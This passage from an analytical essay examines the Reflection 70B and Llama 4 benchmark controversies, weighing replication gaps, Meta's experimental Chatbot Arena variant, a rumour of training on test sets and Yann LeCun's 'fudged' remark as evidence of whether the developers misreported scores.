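Sceptics were not satisfied, and one Reddit user pointed out that Chaudhary had had a month to train a new model that called itself Claude. Posting a digital fingerprint of the model's files on launch day would have ruled this out. Another user found the phrase "as an AI language model" many times in the released training data, which suggests that ChatGPT had written much of it. That would innocently explain why the model called itself ChatGPT, but it explains less well why it called itself Claude.

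Shumer's announcement credited the model's success to Glaive's data, but he revealed only later that he had invested in the company, in what he called a small amount. The investment is a more specific motive than the general wish for a high score, but it doesn't show that he knew the scores were wrong. On 9 September DailyAI reported that Shumer still insisted on the original results. IBM reports that he apologised five days after the launch, writing "I got ahead of myself". In October he acknowledged that the model had not reached the scores he had reported.

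The inflation was negligent by the developers' own account. Chaudhary wrote that "we shouldn't have launched without testing" and admitted that neither he nor Shumer had checked whether people could easily download and run the model. A finding of recklessness or deceit would need evidence of what each of them knew before 5 September, such as an earlier warning about the grader or logs showing where the private service sent its requests. No such evidence is public. VentureBeat reported no independent confirmation of the corrected scores, and Shumer was still trying to reproduce them.

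### What Meta disclosed about Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025) advertised Maverick's "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and, in the same sentence, gave a rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena for "an experimental chat version". The sentence therefore combined the cost of the publicly downloadable model with the rating of a version that was not available for download.

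That rating put the experimental version second on the leaderboard. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Meta's materials described this version in small print as "optimized for conversationality". An outsider could have learned on the first day, by reading the small print, that the rating belonged to a different version, but many didn't notice. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher who had been impressed by the ranking, told The Verge he regretted not reading it.

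LMArena responded within days by publishing more than 2,000 of the contests and adding the released version to the site. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), whereas the experimental version had ranked second. Ranks can exaggerate differences because neighbouring models often have very close scores, but it is hard to explain a 30-place gap that way. In the published contests, the experimental version wrote longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When the site adjusted its ratings for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second to fifth.

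The operators wrote that Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They also changed the policy, though The Verge notes that Meta had not explicitly broken the rules in place before the change. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and had now released its open version. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that the entry had "Experimental" in its name, but that the leaderboard had no notice that the result didn't apply to the freely available model.

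### The other Llama 4 scores

The leaderboard dispute spread to Meta's other results, but re-runs found much less to dispute there. The gap between Maverick's reported and re-run scores on GPQA Diamond was unremarkable. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of 101 at release on an index that combines many benchmarks. In Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the leaderboard result "fake" but the other evaluation scores "solid".

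One of the early re-runs, by Artificial Analysis, wrongly marked multiple-choice answers as incorrect if they took the form "The best answer is A". After Artificial Analysis began accepting them, Scout's score on its index rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50. Part of the gap between Meta's figures for Scout and the first set of results therefore came from Artificial Analysis's grader.

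An anonymous post, apparently by someone leaving Meta, fed a rumour that the company had trained its models on benchmark test sets. The writer, quoted in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, said they had asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report and had heard that the company's vice-president of AI had resigned for the same reason. Lambert thought the recent departure of Meta's head of AI research was probably unrelated to Llama 4. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president of generative AI, said of the test-set claim, "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to hosting services still adjusting their software.

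Al-Dahle's explanation is plausible for the differences between hosting services, which Epoch AI has also seen with other new models. It cannot explain the leaderboard gap, because Meta had submitted a different version of the model to the leaderboard. The test-set allegation needs separate evidence, such as a comparison of old and new questions with other models as controls. An anonymous post adds little until someone can verify who wrote it.

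Meta's choice of benchmarks can also be criticized. The company advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once, and supported this largely with a test of finding one fact hidden in a long text. Lambert considers that test necessary but not sufficient. When the writing site Fiction.live tested whether models could follow a story of 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Some of the shortfall may have come from hosting faults, which Lambert suspected were worst for models that read very long texts.

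In April 2025 an investigator could already have been sure that somebody at Meta knew the rated version differed from the released one, because the launch post mentioned it. The open question was whether Meta expected readers to miss the difference. Meta had 27 private variants on the site, which shows that it put effort into the rating. The Verge also cites a report by The Information that Meta had delayed the launch because the model fell short of internal expectations, which would give it a motive specific to this release. However, Meta had labelled the version as experimental, and the rules did not forbid it. The Decoder wrote that other developers probably tuned their models for the site in similar ways.

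### Yann LeCun's remark

In January 2026 the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, who was leaving Meta. He said the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him more fully, adding that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", and its headline presented this as Meta's AI chief confirming manipulation.

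LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, but he had not worked on Llama 4. In a post reported in The Decoder's *Meta AI's Yann LeCun says he played only an indirect role*, he wrote that he had not been involved in any Llama model, apart from a very indirect role in Llama 1 and pushing for the open release of Llama 2. A separate product group, GenAI, had built Llama 2, 3 and 4. LeCun may have heard about the testing from people who took part, but the published remarks don't name a source. He also openly disagreed with Meta over the direction of its AI work and was starting a company based on a rival approach. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him calling large language models a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence.

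LeCun may have meant only that Meta used one version for Chatbot Arena and another for everything else, which the company had disclosed on launch day. In that case his remark added a colleague's judgement that the practice was improper, but no new fact. He may instead have meant that Meta also chose among versions for the benchmarks in its main results table, which would be new and more serious. The small GPQA gap is consistent with both readings, because the re-run could easily have missed a gain of several points.

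LeCun's remark is also compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, since Al-Dahle denied training on test sets and LeCun did not allege it. To tell which meaning is right, an investigator would need the item-by-item answers behind each of Meta's published scores, and would check whether they all came from one model.

LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole GenAI organisation. Accounting researchers treat a company's own disciplinary action as a sign that an error was deliberate. That sign is weaker here, because the model's poor reception from critics might alone have led to the reorganisation. The account of Zuckerberg's reasons comes from LeCun.

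### The signals side by side

| Signal | Reflection 70B | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Replication gap | Large. The first public files did worse than the model they came from | Small on GPQA Diamond, but second against 32nd on the chat leaderboard |
| Arithmetic | Passed the two scores that the developers withdrew, questioned one that they reproduced | GPQA score possible only as an average; the test does not apply to ratings |
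| Selection | Best-of-N selection is too weak to explain the MATH score | 27 private variants on the leaderboard site |
| Direction of errors | One bug raised two scores, and something unexplained had lowered MMLU | The choice of version favoured Meta, while an outsider's grading rule hurt it |
| Concealment | Alleged use of other companies' models, which Chaudhary denies; late disclosure of the stake in Glaive | Version labelled "experimental", but no plain statement that the rating did not apply to the release |
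| Response to challenge | New files, private access and an apology within five days; data and code after a month | Denial of test-set training and a defence of custom variants; the site's operators published the contests |

The two cases differ most clearly on concealment, if that is judged by whether outsiders could identify the model that earned the score. For Llama 4, they could do so from Meta's own announcement, and LMArena ranked the released version a week later. For Reflection 70B, nobody outside could match the private service to any released file. Comparing wrong answers from the service and Claude while the service was still running would have given strong evidence for or against the accusation about Claude, and would have needed only a few hundred questions and access to both models.

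The arithmetic check was misleading for Reflection 70B, and the size of the replication gap would have been a misleading way to rank the two developers by intent. Reflection had a much larger gap on standard benchmarks, but its developers have reported a bug that accounts for part of it. Llama 4's gap on GPQA Diamond was small enough to ignore, yet Meta certainly knew when it published Llama 4's best-known score that the score belonged to a different version of the model.
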